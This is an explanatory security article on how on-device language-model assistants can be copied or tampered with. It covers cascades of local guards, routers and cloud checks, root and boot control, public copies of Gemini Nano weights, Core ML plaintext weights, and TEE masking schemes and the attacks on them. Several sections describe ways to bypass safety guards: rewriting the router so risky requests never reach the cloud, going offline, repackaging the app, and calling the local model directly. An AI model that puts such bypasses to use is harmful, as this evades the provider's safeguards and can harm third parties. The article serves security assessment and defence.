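# Extraction and tampering of on-device language models and routing logic

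## How a phone-and-cloud assistant works and what its user can control

An on-device language model runs on a user's phone or computer instead of on a provider's servers. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files on the device, and anyone who has the weights and compatible software can run the model. Consumer hardware can run only small models, currently those with a few billion weights. Many assistants therefore use a small local model for easy requests and send harder or riskier ones to a larger cloud model. This is called a cascade. Apple Intelligence is one example, with Private Cloud Compute (PCC) as its cloud half, and Google provides components that Android developers can use to build others.

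A local model avoids the charge for using a cloud model, answers without network delay and keeps working offline. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on self-checks for small models that run without cloud support, puts the price of a frontier model's output at $50 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

Much of a phone-and-cloud assistant runs on hardware that the provider does not control. Whoever controls the device may be able to extract the model, either by copying its weights or by recovering a close substitute. They may also be able to tamper with the assistant by changing the weights, the on-device safety check or the code that decides what goes to the cloud. How much extraction or tampering matters depends on which parts run on the device, which run in the cloud, and who can access them.

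### One request through the cascade

Tern, an assistant invented for this example, is a phone app that downloads a local model of three billion weights into its own storage after installation. A local guard, stored beside the model, uses a small classifier and a short list of rules to sort each request into ordinary, doubtful or prohibited. A router, which is a few lines of code in the app, then keeps the request on the phone or sends it to the cloud. On the maker's servers, a cloud guard checks every incoming request and every outgoing answer, and a much larger cloud model produces the answers. The servers also request attestation, which is a signed statement about the state of the phone or the app, backed by the hardware or the platform vendor.

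Suppose a user asks Tern to soften a note to a landlord. The local guard marks the request as ordinary, and the router sends it to the local model because it is short. The model rewrites the note, the guard checks the result and the app displays it, all without sending anything to a server. If the user then asks whether two heart medicines are safe together, the guard marks the request as doubtful and the router escalates it to the cloud guard and cloud model. The local guard refuses prohibited requests without escalating them. If it flags something the local model has written, the app discards the answer and escalates the request.

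Real systems have most of these parts. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes small guard models that check text before and after generation, including Meta's lightweight Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. These guards are in software around the main model, while the model's own trained refusals are a separate safeguard in its weights. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on its developer forum, Apple explains that developers can turn the guardrails off in some cases and that the model may still refuse.

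Routers tend to be simple. An example from Firebase (2025), Google's platform for app developers, routes by word count, sending short sentences to the on-device model and longer text to the cloud model, with the cutoff at 15 words. Google's *Hybrid inference* offers four settings, which the developer writes into the app's code: device first, cloud first, device only and cloud only. It also suggests custom rules based on network delay, battery level or the complexity of the request, and names Google's keyboard, Gboard, as a product that routes its proofreading and rewriting this way. Ezan (2026), in *Experimental hybrid inference and new Gemini models for Android*, described Google's first Android version, still experimental in April, as a simple rule-based approach, with more sophisticated routing to come.

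None of these criteria concerns safety. A developer who wants risky requests to reach the cloud has to add that rule to the code on the phone. Under the cloud-first setting, an offline device answers with its local model, so a user can keep a request away from the cloud by switching off the network, without altering any code.

Research papers sometimes use these words more narrowly. In *HARISSA*, a router chooses a model from the request alone, while a cascade lets the small model answer first, scores the answer and sends the request to a larger model if the score is low. Tern does both. The difference matters little for security because the choice happens on the device either way.

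The order of the steps matters more. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) split the safety work around a small model into four decisions: whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to support an answer, and whether to release the answer. They then left the checks in place and cut the links between them. Without the admission gate, the system released substantially more answers that it should have blocked. When the final check no longer received the evidence gathered in earlier steps, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. The researchers made these cuts themselves in a test system that handled one question at a time, so the figures do not measure an attack. But they are a good reason to distrust any assessment that scores the guard, router and output check separately, because altering an early step can make a later one fail even if the later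 one is unchanged.

The design of Zhou and colleagues also keeps rules and thresholds in configuration, outside the model, so that the developer can revise them without retraining. It admits any request that matches its list of harmless patterns, whatever the classifier reports. This is convenient on a server, but on a phone anyone who can write to the app's storage can change these settings, and a short list of them may override the guard model.

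The cloud model adds more protection when the local model is weaker. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a tiny local model of 28 million weights begins the reply and a cloud model finishes it. On 80 prompts that the system should not answer directly, the local model refused 31 and the cloud model steered 33 of the other 49 to harmless replies, so 64 ended safely. Without the cloud, only the 31 refusals are certain. The other 49 would not all do damage, because the count covers only explicit refusals and such a small model can have little dangerous knowledge to pass on. The cloud model's 33 interventions are clear examples of escalation safeguards, which are protections that work only if the request reaches the cloud.

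### Root access, boot control and the layers beneath the app

Tern's weights, guard and router are files and code inside an app, so their security depends largely on the operating system. Phones run each app in a sandbox, which prevents it from reading other apps' private files.

Root access, which is full administrative control of a running operating system, removes that barrier. According to an older edition of the Android Open Source Project's security documentation, root has full access to all applications and their data, and Android does not prevent a user with root access from modifying the system itself.

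Boot control is control of how the device starts. A small program called the bootloader checks the phone's operating system before starting it. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, a locked phone starts only a properly signed system, while an unlocked one shows a warning and starts whatever system is installed. Unlocking wipes the user's data. It also requires someone to be holding the phone, because the Android Open Source Project's requirements for Android devices include physical confirmation (*9.10. Device Integrity*). A locked phone can still run a custom system if its owner can install their own signing key, as Google's Pixel phones allow. A notice should then appear at every start.

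Apple protects its system files with a sealed system volume. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every piece of data on the volume, then hashes those hashes until one value, the seal, covers everything. Apple signs the seal. According to Apple's *Signed system volume security*, the device verifies the seal every time it starts, and the file system checks data against its hash whenever software reads it. Owners of iPhones and iPads cannot turn this off without a jailbreak, an exploit that removes Apple's restrictions. Mac owners can turn it off by choosing a lower security mode and switching off FileVault, the disk encryption.

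Many phones have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data safe from the main operating system. In a typical use, copy-protected video, the keys stay in the TEE and the main processor handles only encrypted content. An ordinary app developer cannot count on getting a program into a TEE, even one that seems well suited to it, like Tern's guard. Trusty, Android's free TEE system, does not support third-party apps, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE*. A single party develops all of Trusty's programs and packages them with the system image. Other TEE systems have their own ways of installing programs.

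The nearest substitute on Android is AICore, the system module that runs Google's small model, Gemini Nano. Google isolates it from most other software on the phone and changes the short list of exceptions only through a full system update. The diagram in Google's *Gemini Nano* places safety checks on both input and output inside the module. An app that relies on AICore gets safety checks that other apps cannot easily tamper with. But AICore is part of the main operating system, so its isolation probably would not protect it from someone with root access.

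Desktop computers put fewer barriers between users and the model. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome downloads a complete Gemini Nano to the user's machine, for instance a variant with two or four billion weights, along with small add-on weights for particular tasks such as proofreading. Most people who own a computer also have administrator rights on it.

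### What attackers at each level can read and change

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles for Core ML, Apple's framework for running models on its devices, and ranked attackers by what they already control. Their ranking fits an assistant like Tern if we leave out the remote attacker, who only sends content such as text messages. Most of the models were small and built for single tasks such as filtering texts, so the findings about what each attacker can reach apply to Tern better than the measured effects do.

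An ordinary app with no special rights is the weakest attacker. It can use the platform's models through public interfaces and load any model file that its sandbox lets it read. It cannot change system files and should not be able to access Tern's private storage. Agyemang and colleagues infer that such an app could read some of Apple's own models, but they ran their demonstrations outside the sandbox, so they have not shown that it can.

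An attacker with root access on a stock device can read every model file and write anywhere outside the sealed volume. This lets the attacker read and change everything in the local half of Tern, because the app downloaded its weights, guard and settings into ordinary storage. Apple enforces code signing when software loads executable code, so it does not protect weights files, which are data. The attacker can copy the models that Apple builds into the operating system but cannot change them. The models that Apple delivers as separate downloads sit outside the sealed volume, as Tern's do, so the attacker can change those too.

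Someone who controls the boot process can also disable the seal. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues suspended the seal and changed 16 bytes in the weights of a system model that chooses between grouping events and showing the latest one. The model's output reversed on seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. Restarting the phone restored the seal and the original predictions. They argue that an attacker with lasting control of the boot process could make such a change permanent, which is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it.

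They also report that nothing checked the weights when the model ran. This seems to contradict Apple's statement that the file system checks data on every read. The most likely explanation is that Apple's check is part of the seal, which the experiment had already suspended, and that model files have no other check. The test therefore cannot show that the edit would have worked with the seal intact.

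An attacker can avoid the ranking altogether by altering a copy of the app's installation package and installing it, which on Android does not require root access. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones, cites researchers who repackaged real Android apps this way. They added code to the step that prepares the model's input and left the models unchanged. Someone who repackaged Tern could change its guard and router however they wanted.

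### Who is harmed

The same alteration can be a nuisance, a breach of contract or an assault, depending on whose device it runs on.

When users alter their own devices, the harm falls on the provider, whose model they copy or whose policy they evade, and on third parties if the altered assistant helps with something dangerous. This is the easiest case for an attacker. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on stored models, and attacks that involve observing a model while it runs, comparatively practical because the attacker can work on their own installation. An owner who wants the phone unlocked also has unlimited time and is not deterred by data wipes, warning screens or requests for physical confirmation.

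The same measures protect users from malware. A malicious app starts with the lowest level of access and cannot press the button that confirms an unlock. Unlocking would also wipe the phone, which would alert the victim. If the app gains root access anyway, it can read the victim's messages directly, so the assistant is only one of several concerns. Tampering with the assistant could still cause further harm, because a modified router could send private requests to a stranger's server, and modified weights could make the model give bad medical advice under a name the victim trusts.

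An altered app that its maker distributes harms the people who install it. Their phones may be locked and unmodified, so a check on the device alone finds nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues describe an example in which an attacker hides a trigger in a traffic-sign recogniser, repackages the app and then sets off the fault with marks on real signs. They also judge repackaging to be impractical and easy to detect once a system is in users' hands. That seems right for apps from an official store, but less so for a "free unlocked version" downloaded from a link. Google recommends App Check, which partly addresses the problem by allowing only the untampered app to call its cloud models. It can cut an altered Tern off from the cloud, but the local model would keep working.

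### Sorting the safeguards by location

An assessor's first task is to list every safeguard, note where it runs, and ask whether it still works when the client (the app and the device under it) sends false reports or none. An attacker who can read and change the client's software can make it label every request as ordinary and never contact the server. The cloud guard is the easiest entry to get wrong. It runs on the provider's machines, out of the attacker's reach, but however good it is, it protects only the requests that a router on the phone sends to it. The list for Tern follows.

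| Safeguard | Where it runs | Does it rely on the client? |
|---|---|---|
| Local model's trained refusals | Phone, in the weights | Yes. They last only while the weights stay unaltered |
| Local guard on requests | Phone, in the app | Yes |
| Local guard on answers | Phone, in the app | Yes |
| Router's rule that doubtful requests go to the cloud | Phone, in the app | Yes |
| Sealed system volume or locked bootloader | Phone, below the app | Not on the app, but boot control defeats it, and it does not cover the app's downloaded files |
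| Attestation | Evidence from the phone, verdict on the server | Partly. The hardware or platform vendor backs the statement, and it can bar a client from the cloud but not from the local model |
| Cloud guard on requests and answers | Provider's servers | Not for requests that arrive. Entirely for those that should have arrived |
| Cloud model's trained refusals | Provider's servers | The same as for the cloud guard |

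## Finding out whether the model can be copied from the device

The local model's weights contain its trained refusals and much of what the provider paid to develop. Before judging how well a product protects the weights, an assessor should check whether someone has already copied the model, because for some products that information is public.

Huang and colleagues distinguish reachability, which means getting hold of a model file, from recoverability, which means getting a working model. Storing a model on a device makes it reachable. But the copied file may be encrypted, in a private format, or missing a part such as the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers a language model works on. A report that someone "extracted" a model may mean only that they reached the file.

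### Gemini Nano in Chrome

The clearest public case involves the copy of Gemini Nano that Chrome downloads to desktop computers. Around June 2024, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face posted a copy and noted that it came from Chrome. The listing, wave-on-discord's *gemini-nano*, contains a 1.78 GB weights file, a manifest, a fingerprint file, a configuration file for running the model and a folder of metadata. The manifest, fingerprint and configuration files are at most 253 bytes each and look like the packaging of an automatic download, so the poster probably copied the whole folder as Chrome had left it.

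The poster first called the file a base model, meaning one that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and warned that it would not be very coherent. They suggested trying it with an adapter, a set of add-on weights like those Chrome downloads for proofreading. In an update they wrote that the model seemed to have some instruction training, and that they no longer knew what the adapter was for. The adapter has its own listing, wave-on-discord's *gemini-nano-adapter*, with a weights file of 119 MB, about 7% of the size of the main one. Google's later documentation suggests that the adapter was made for a particular feature. Chrome downloads adapters only for features that need them, and every new version of the main model requires new adapters. A copied adapter is therefore useful only for its own task and with the matching version of the model.

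Another posting is titled *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. Canary is a test version of Chrome. The poster says that people with a recent enough version already have the model file on their computer, among the browser's data in their user account. They also explain how to run it with MediaPipe, Google's toolkit for running models on devices.

A larger file, dejanseo's *gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin*, appeared later and was also on Hugging Face by November 2024. It is 3.17 GB, and its listing does not mention Chrome. Another user, QuietImpostor, converted weights labelled Gemini Nano V2 into a format that researchers commonly use, and posted them as *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*. The converted version has 3.24 billion weights, about one for each byte of dejanseo's file, so the two postings may well hold the same model.

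QuietImpostor described the original conversion code as very slow and full of bugs, and had two AI models fix it. QuietImpostor wrote that the new version should be easier to get working as a Gemma 2 model (Gemma is Google's family of openly released models), but did not report success. Reaching the file took almost no skill, and Google's toolkit could apparently run it, but moving the model to other software took considerable work.

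Nobody seems to have broken any protection to get these files. None of the posters mentions a key, decryption or a bypassed control, and the Canary poster treats the file as something that users of that version already have. Google's guide to how Chrome manages the model covers downloading, updating and deleting it, but does not mention encryption. No poster states outright that the file was unprotected, but the inference is strong because people copied an ordinary file from their own user accounts and needed neither root access nor boot control.

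The posters also did not prove that their files match what Google distributes. An assessor with a genuine copy of the same version could easily check dejanseo's file by comparing that copy's hash with the one Hugging Face displays.

The model's file drew wide attention only in May 2026, because of the disk space it took up. Weatherbed's *Chrome automatically downloads 4GB Gemini Nano AI model file* reported that people looking into unexplained losses of disk space were finding a 4 GB file of weights. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported rumours that the file was a virus or spyware. Google told Android Authority that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model supports scam detection and developer tools without sending users' data to the cloud, and that it uninstalls automatically if the device is low on resources. Google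 added that it had begun rolling out a setting in February that lets users turn the model off and remove it.

In that statement, Google responded to a complaint about storage and consent. It did not mention the copies from 2024 or say whether it considers the weights secret.

Deleting the model from one computer doesn't remove copies on others. wave-on-discord's upload was still online when Hugging Face listed it as five months old. According to Google, Chrome updates the model by downloading the whole new version, not just the changes, so anyone who could copy one version can copy the next in the same way unless Google changes how Chrome stores it.

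### Apple's language models

For Apple Intelligence, one web search and one search of research papers turned up no first-hand report of anyone extracting the language models' weights. Those searches were not exhaustive, and someone could have copied the weights without announcing it, so the lack of a report is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Several other findings about Apple are easy to mistake for such a report.

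The oldest report concerns prompts, the written instructions that Apple's software gives the model along with the user's text. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, described how a Reddit user had found them as readable text in a test version of macOS. One prompt limited email replies to 50 words. Another was for labeling image requests as safe or unsafe, and listed twelve unsafe categories, from drugs to weapons. Willison expected the image filter to be easy to trick, but did not report testing it. The discovery exposed part of an on-device safety filter, which is useful to someone who wants to evade it, but did not expose the model's weights.

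Model weights found online may also have come from Apple itself. According to *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026), developers could make their own adapters for Apple's on-device model until Apple dropped the feature in version 27 of its operating systems. Training an adapter normally requires the weights of the model it adapts, so Apple may have supplied some weights to developers. An assessor who finds "Apple weights" online should first compare them with Apple's developer material. If they match, Apple chose to release them, and they are not evidence of whether anyone can copy a model from a locked phone.

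Simon mainly studied the newer model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, which Apple describes as its most powerful on-device model. It has 20 billion weights, many more than a phone or laptop would normally run, but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Simon observed it on a MacBook Pro in October 2026. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he did not open any model files or dump memory, and he left the Mac's system protection on. He recorded which files the system read, where in each file it read and how much, but not the contents.

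From this he could tell that the Mac keeps 636 MiB of the main model loaded and leaves the rest in a 4.95 GB file, fetching the parts each prompt needs. Two much smaller safety models, with 300 million weights each, run in a separate process. These details are valuable to anyone planning to copy the model because they identify the file that holds most of it and the size of that file. They do not show whether Apple encrypts the file, because a trace of positions and amounts could look much the same either way.

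The design may also make it harder to copy the model from memory. One snapshot of an ordinary running model's memory could capture every weight. With Core Advanced, it would capture only the permanently loaded part and whatever the latest prompt had loaded. An attacker would need many snapshots, with prompts varied enough to load every part of the model, or would have to try to copy the model file instead. Apple presents the design as a way to save memory, so any protection is a side effect.

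### The Core ML census

The evidence of readable weights on Apple devices comes from the 1,137 Core ML artifacts (model files, compiled bundles and loose data files) that Agyemang and colleagues collected. They did not test Apple's language model. Their models are mostly small and built for a single task. The one most similar to a language model is an 18.2 MiB network for completing code, and the file that Simon observed is about 260 times as large.

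Of the 1,137 artifacts, 368 exposed learned parameters in plaintext, so software can read them without a key. Many of them could be obtained without a device, because six of the eight sources were images of Apple's operating systems, which anyone can download. Locks and access controls on a phone do not protect a model that is also in a public download. The exception is models that a device fetches after setup, which the researchers obtained for iOS 26.1 from a jailbroken virtual iPhone.

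The researchers' software checked for plaintext in two ways. For file formats that keep parameters in a known place, it looked there. For compiled bundles, it sampled up to 64 KiB from each weight file and read up to 4,096 values as 32-bit numbers, trying seven starting points. It counted a file as plaintext if at least 95% of the values were finite and their standard deviation was below one million.

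The limit on the standard deviation is the main way to distinguish real weights from encrypted data. Real weights are mostly small and close together, so their standard deviation is low. Encrypted data looks random, and if we read random bytes as 32-bit numbers, 255 out of 256 are finite, so an encrypted file would easily satisfy the first condition. But those values would range from tiny fractions to numbers with more than 30 digits, so the file would fail the second.

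The test has a gap, which Agyemang and colleagues point out. A sample in which every value is the same has a standard deviation of zero and passes. The identical values could be blank padding at the start of a file, which would reveal nothing about the data after it. Of the 281 weights files that passed, 43 passed only on samples like this. Requiring some variation leaves 238.

The 43 doubtful files contain 192.47 of the 369.61 MiB that the researchers counted as plaintext, or just over half. Thirteen of them belong to the model that listens for Siri's wake word. The researchers give stricter figures for files and data but not for the headline number of 368 artifacts, so that number is best quoted with this caveat.

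The other 769 artifacts may be unprotected too. The test looked for ordinary 32-bit numbers, and 262 artifacts are labelled as storing weights in more compact formats, which software that supports them can read just as easily. Agyemang and colleagues found no encryption in any format that their software recognised, and they consider 368 a lower bound. Many of the 1,137 artifacts are copies of the same model from different platforms. For example, all 22 uncompiled model files from the iPad are identical to files from the iPhone.

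Reading the numbers was easier than recovering working models. The researchers examined 855 compiled bundles and rebuilt 155 of them to run in standard desktop tools. Another 566 worked through Apple's own runtime without conversion. For the American English text filter, they had the whole network but not the tokenizer or the step that turns words into the network's input, so they made a substitute, and their results for that filter are approximate. A language model copied without its tokenizer would have a similar problem, although Simon could partly work out Core Advanced's tokenizer by watching how it counts text.

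Apple appears to rely on the operating system to control access to these small models and does not also encrypt their weights. It may treat its largest and most expensive model differently, but the census does not settle this.

### Models in phone apps since 2020

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 apps with machine-learning models on the device, of which 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models. Anyone could copy a model from one of these 602 by downloading the app and unpacking it. On Google Play, 26% of the machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, one of the Chinese stores.

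To find encrypted files, the researchers measured entropy, which is how random a file's bytes look on a scale from 0 to 8, and used a threshold of 7.99. Compressed files also score high, so they filtered out the kinds of compression they recognised. When they closely examined 23 Google Play apps that the test had marked as encrypted, they found that two used no encryption and one used no machine learning. The true share of unprotected apps was therefore probably somewhat above 41%. The paper gives the unprotected share of models as 77%, but its totals of 4,254 out of 6,522 come to 65%.

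The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from memory, since an app has to decrypt a model before running it. They ran the apps on their own phones and used common tools. Out of 82 apps, they got the model to run in 29 and recovered decrypted models from 18 of those. The paper reports this as 66%, although 18 out of 29 is 62%.

The researchers never got the model to run in 53 apps, so those apps should not count as successes for encryption. Some would not install or did not work with the researchers' tools. Others, including many loan and banking apps, required a local phone number or bank account to start the feature, and a real customer of the bank would have both. The 11 apps whose models ran but were missed by the tools are a better test of encryption, though the researchers had deliberately kept those tools simple.

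Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it, and another encrypted its models twice. The researchers recovered the models from both apps, because each app still had to hold the decrypted weights in memory at some point. Many apps also shared models licensed from the same supplier. The 18 recovered models were in use in 347 apps, so a developer could have protected its own app well and still lost the model through another app.

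Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked and heard back from five. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models. One was waiting for hardware that could encrypt them securely.

These results are now too dated to be a good guide to current rates. The recovered models were no larger than 20 MB and mostly did tasks such as recognising faces or reading identity cards. Even the smaller Gemini Nano file from 2024 is about 90 times that size. The sample also left out apps that download their models after installation. The researchers found 109 apps that had machine-learning software but no model inside, and Tern would have been one of them.

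*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review of 61 papers, lists model theft among the most prevalent threats to on-device models. It also notes that many phone frameworks convert models into a form that can be run but not trained, so an attacker who wants the original has to rebuild it from optimised code. An attacker who only wants to use the model can skip that step. Automation has also reduced the work. According to Huang and colleagues, a tool called DeMistify finds, extracts and reuses models from apps at scale.

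Even so, Huang and colleagues describe model theft as "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and their own software for running models. An attacker then has to work out which file is the model, how to decrypt it and how to run it. The paper also describes side-channel attacks, which use indirect signals such as power use. These mainly recover a model's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers). For a local language model, the architecture alone would often be of little value to an attacker, because many providers build on published designs and the value is in the weights.

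An attacker can also build a close substitute without reading any weights. Huang and colleagues cite researchers who collected a model's outputs inside real Android apps and trained substitutes on them that were good enough to find inputs that also caused errors in the original. The models were small, and imitating a language model with billions of weights would take far more queries and computing. But a local model has no per-query charge and usually no server to limit the number of queries, so encryption alone does not rule out this kind of copying.

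### Open file, encrypted file or memory only

To classify a product, an assessor can ask what a person would have after copying everything that the product stores on the device.

If copying the model from the device gives a usable set of weights, the product has an open file. Examples are Gemini Nano in Chrome, the 602 apps from 2020, and the Core ML models with clearly readable weights. The usual proof is that public software loads the file, or that its values look like weights across much more than one small sample. The remaining question is who can read the file, which may be any user of the computer, only someone with root access, or anyone who downloads the installation package.

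The model file is encrypted if someone who copies it cannot read it without a key. High entropy alone does not prove this, because compression produces it too. The developer should be able to say which encryption the product uses and where the key is. If the app contains the key, or code that can compute it, one capable attacker only has to find the key once and can then publish it or the weights, after which the encryption no longer protects the model.

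In the strictest of the three classes, the stored file is encrypted and the key is out of the attacker's reach, for instance in hardware, so the weights are readable only in memory while the model runs. This is safer than keeping the key inside the app, but people who own the device can run the model as often as they like and try again after every failure. The results from 2020 are a reason not to treat this class as safe. The next section covers how much protection encryption and masking can add.

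Apple's Core Advanced cannot be classified yet because nobody has published evidence on whether its file is encrypted. An assessment should record the file as "unknown" rather than "protected".

The class should reflect the easiest copy to obtain. The same weights may be in an older release, a desktop version, a public system image or another company's app. For example, Android isolates Gemini Nano inside AICore, while Chrome puts a version in the user's files on a desktop computer. If the two versions are closely related, the isolation on the phone does little to keep the weights secret, though it still makes them harder to alter there.

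If Tern's maker does not encrypt the weights, they are in an open file, which someone with root access can read but other apps on a stock phone cannot. The app downloads this file from a server after installation, so the assessor should also check what the server requires before sending it. If the server sends the weights to any client that requests them, anyone can get them without root access or even a phone.

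## Protecting the weights with encryption and masking

Tern's maker could encrypt the weights file, but the phone still has to run the model. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is often too slow for a language model that has to answer quickly, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026). Practical products therefore decrypt the weights somewhere on the device, and the protection depends on who can read them there. With ordinary file encryption, the decrypted weights sit in the app's memory. Masking instead tries to keep the true weights inside a TEE while the main processor does most of the arithmetic.

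### Apple's encrypted app models

Apple provides file encryption for Core ML models. Its 2020 developer talk, *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*, explains how it works. Apple's server generates a key, keeps it and sends a copy to the developer, whose tools use it to encrypt the model. The model can ship inside the app or be downloaded later. When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it on the device, so later loads don't need a network connection. The file on disk stays encrypted, and the decrypted model exists only in memory. *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, part of Apple's current documentation, still describes the same encryption at build time, after which the app loads the encrypted model like any other.

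Encryption protects the model file from anyone who unpacks the app or steals a backup. It does much less against the phone's owner, because the phone holds the encrypted file, the key and the software that decrypts the file. The developer also has a copy of the key. Apple's engineers suggested keeping it in a repository shared by the developer's team, and a leak from there would let someone decrypt the file without attacking a phone.

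In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Pastuszak (2026) tested how far a skilled attacker could get. He found that Apple encrypts the models with AES-128, a standard cipher, and that FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key. Apple has heavily obfuscated FairPlay's code to make it hard to follow. Pastuszak could not extract the key from the device, so he never decrypted the file. He then took control of a running app that had already loaded its model and ran the model on inputs of his choosing.

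FairPlay kept the weights from him but did not stop him from using the model. That would be a serious gap for Tern, because someone who can call the local model directly can skip the local guard, the router and any instructions the app adds to a request, leaving only the refusals trained into the weights. They can also collect as many answers as they like to train a substitute.

Sun and colleagues read the decrypted weights of Android apps from memory. Pastuszak did not report trying this method. Apple's key handling is probably stronger than what most of those Android developers built themselves, but an attacker who can read the app's memory does not need the key.

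Encryption also adds a way for the model to fail. In *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer writes that encrypted models suddenly stopped loading for users, though the app hadn't changed, because Apple's server reported no record of the key. If Tern's maker encrypted the local guard's classifier this way, they would have to decide what the assistant does when the guard won't load. If the assistant continued without it, a server fault would cause a safety failure.

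All of this applies to Core ML. At its 2026 developer conference, Apple announced a successor, Core AI, designed to run large language models on the device (InfoQ, *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI*, 2026). Developers who move to Core AI should confirm that it offers equivalent encryption.

### Multiplying by weights that stay hidden

Decrypting the weights only inside a TEE would avoid exposing them in ordinary memory, but the TEEs in common devices have little secure memory and are much slower than the graphics processor (GPU) or other chips that normally run a language model. As a compromise, researchers split the work between the TEE and the faster chips.

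Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer takes a table of numbers representing the text so far, X, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W. These multiplications involve nearly all of the weights that the provider wants to hide. The steps in between, such as rescaling the results, are light enough for a TEE. So the TEE does the light steps itself and hands over the multiplications in disguise:

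1. The TEE releases O(W), a masked version of the weights.
2. The main processor computes X·O(W) and returns the result.
3. The TEE removes the effect of the mask, which leaves XW, the result that the model needs.

The main processor has access to X, O(W) and their product, but never to W or XW. This kind of masking protects the provider's weights but not the privacy of X.

Dense random noise hides the weights better than any other mask. The TEE adds a random number to every weight, so that O(W) = W + R, where R is as large as W. When the processor returns X(W + R), the TEE subtracts XR to get XW. An observer who sees W + R learns very little about W if the noise is strong. But the TEE must first compute XR, which takes as much work as computing XW directly, so offloading the multiplication saves the TEE no computation.

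Some schemes compute the effect of the noise in advance, so that only a subtraction remains when the model runs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports weaknesses in that approach. Most recent designs instead use masks with a simple structure, which the TEE can undo with little computation.

A two-by-two example shows how such a mask works and where it leaks. The matrix W = [[1,2],[3,4]], written row by row, has columns (1,3) and (2,4). The TEE swaps the columns, then multiplies the new first column by 2 and the new second by 3. The result is O(W) = [[4,3],[8,9]], with columns (4,8) and (3,9).

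Let X = [1,1]. The main processor adds up each column of the masked matrix and returns [12,12]. The TEE only has to divide the first number by 2 and the second by 3, which gives [6,4], and swap them to get [4,6]. Multiplying X by the original W gives the same answer, since 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6.

The released matrix differs from W only in the order and length of its columns. The column (4,8) is (2,4) doubled, and (3,9) is (1,3) tripled, so every column still points in its original direction.

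Those directions matter because many private models start from public ones. Suppose the provider fine-tuned W from an open model whose columns are (1.1, 2.9) and (2.1, 3.9). The second number is about 2.6 times the first in one column and about 1.9 times in the other. The released columns have ratios of 2 and 3, so the first clearly matches (2.1, 3.9) and the second matches (1.1, 2.9). Real columns are easier to match than these because they contain hundreds of numbers, and unrelated columns of that length rarely point in similar directions.

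### Four kinds of mask

In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that seven published schemes use only four kinds of mask between them. The example above combines two of the four. This Tsinghua University team is not the one behind *SAFESHIELD*.

| Mask | What it does to the weights | How the TEE undoes it | What stays visible |
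|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders the columns | Puts the results back in order | Every column, in the wrong place |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides each result by that number | The direction of every column |
| Sparse mask | Adds noise to a small fraction of the weights | Subtracts the effect of those few changes | Nearly all of the weights |
| Low-rank mask | Adds noise to every weight, built from a few repeated patterns | Subtracts the noise through two small multiplications | The part of each column that the patterns do not touch |

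A low-rank mask can look like dense noise because it can change every weight in a matrix, but it has a simpler structure. BERT-Base, one of the models in the study, has weight matrices with 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights each. In a rank-2 mask, the noise in each column is a mixture of the same two patterns, so the TEE can represent the whole mask with 3,072 numbers. Undoing the mask takes about 3,072 multiplications per token, compared with 589,824 for a dense mask.

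That saving also weakens the protection. A column of 768 numbers can vary in 768 independent directions, but the noise affects only two of them. Anyone who identifies those two directions can ignore them and see the rest of every column without noise.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any efficient combination of the four masks, in any order and with any number of repeats, reduces to the form (W + S + L)DΠ, where S is one sparse mask, L is one low-rank mask, D is one scaling and Π is one permutation. For example, two permutations in a row are equivalent to a single permutation. Stacking many layers of these masks therefore gives the same kind of scheme as using four, and an attack on the general form threatens every such combination.

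### What an attacker recovered

Attackers had already broken some of these schemes one at a time. The ArrowMatch attack defeats permutation and scaling by matching the directions of masked columns to those of a public model. The researchers who devised it also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions by adding a shared vector to all of them before shuffling. Adding this vector amounts to a low-rank mask, and in August 2026 *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reported using that low-rank structure to break ArrowCloak. A month later, Zhou and colleagues attacked the general form of these schemes.

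The study assumes an attacker who owns the device and records everything that passes between the TEE and the main processor. It treats the TEE itself as secure, and excludes side-channel attacks on the hardware and newer GPUs with their own isolation. Many schemes change the mask every few rounds, so the attacker collects several differently masked versions of the same weights. The attacker also knows which public model the provider started from and has labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. The goal is to build a substitute that performs within five percentage points of the original on a task, not to copy every weight exactly.

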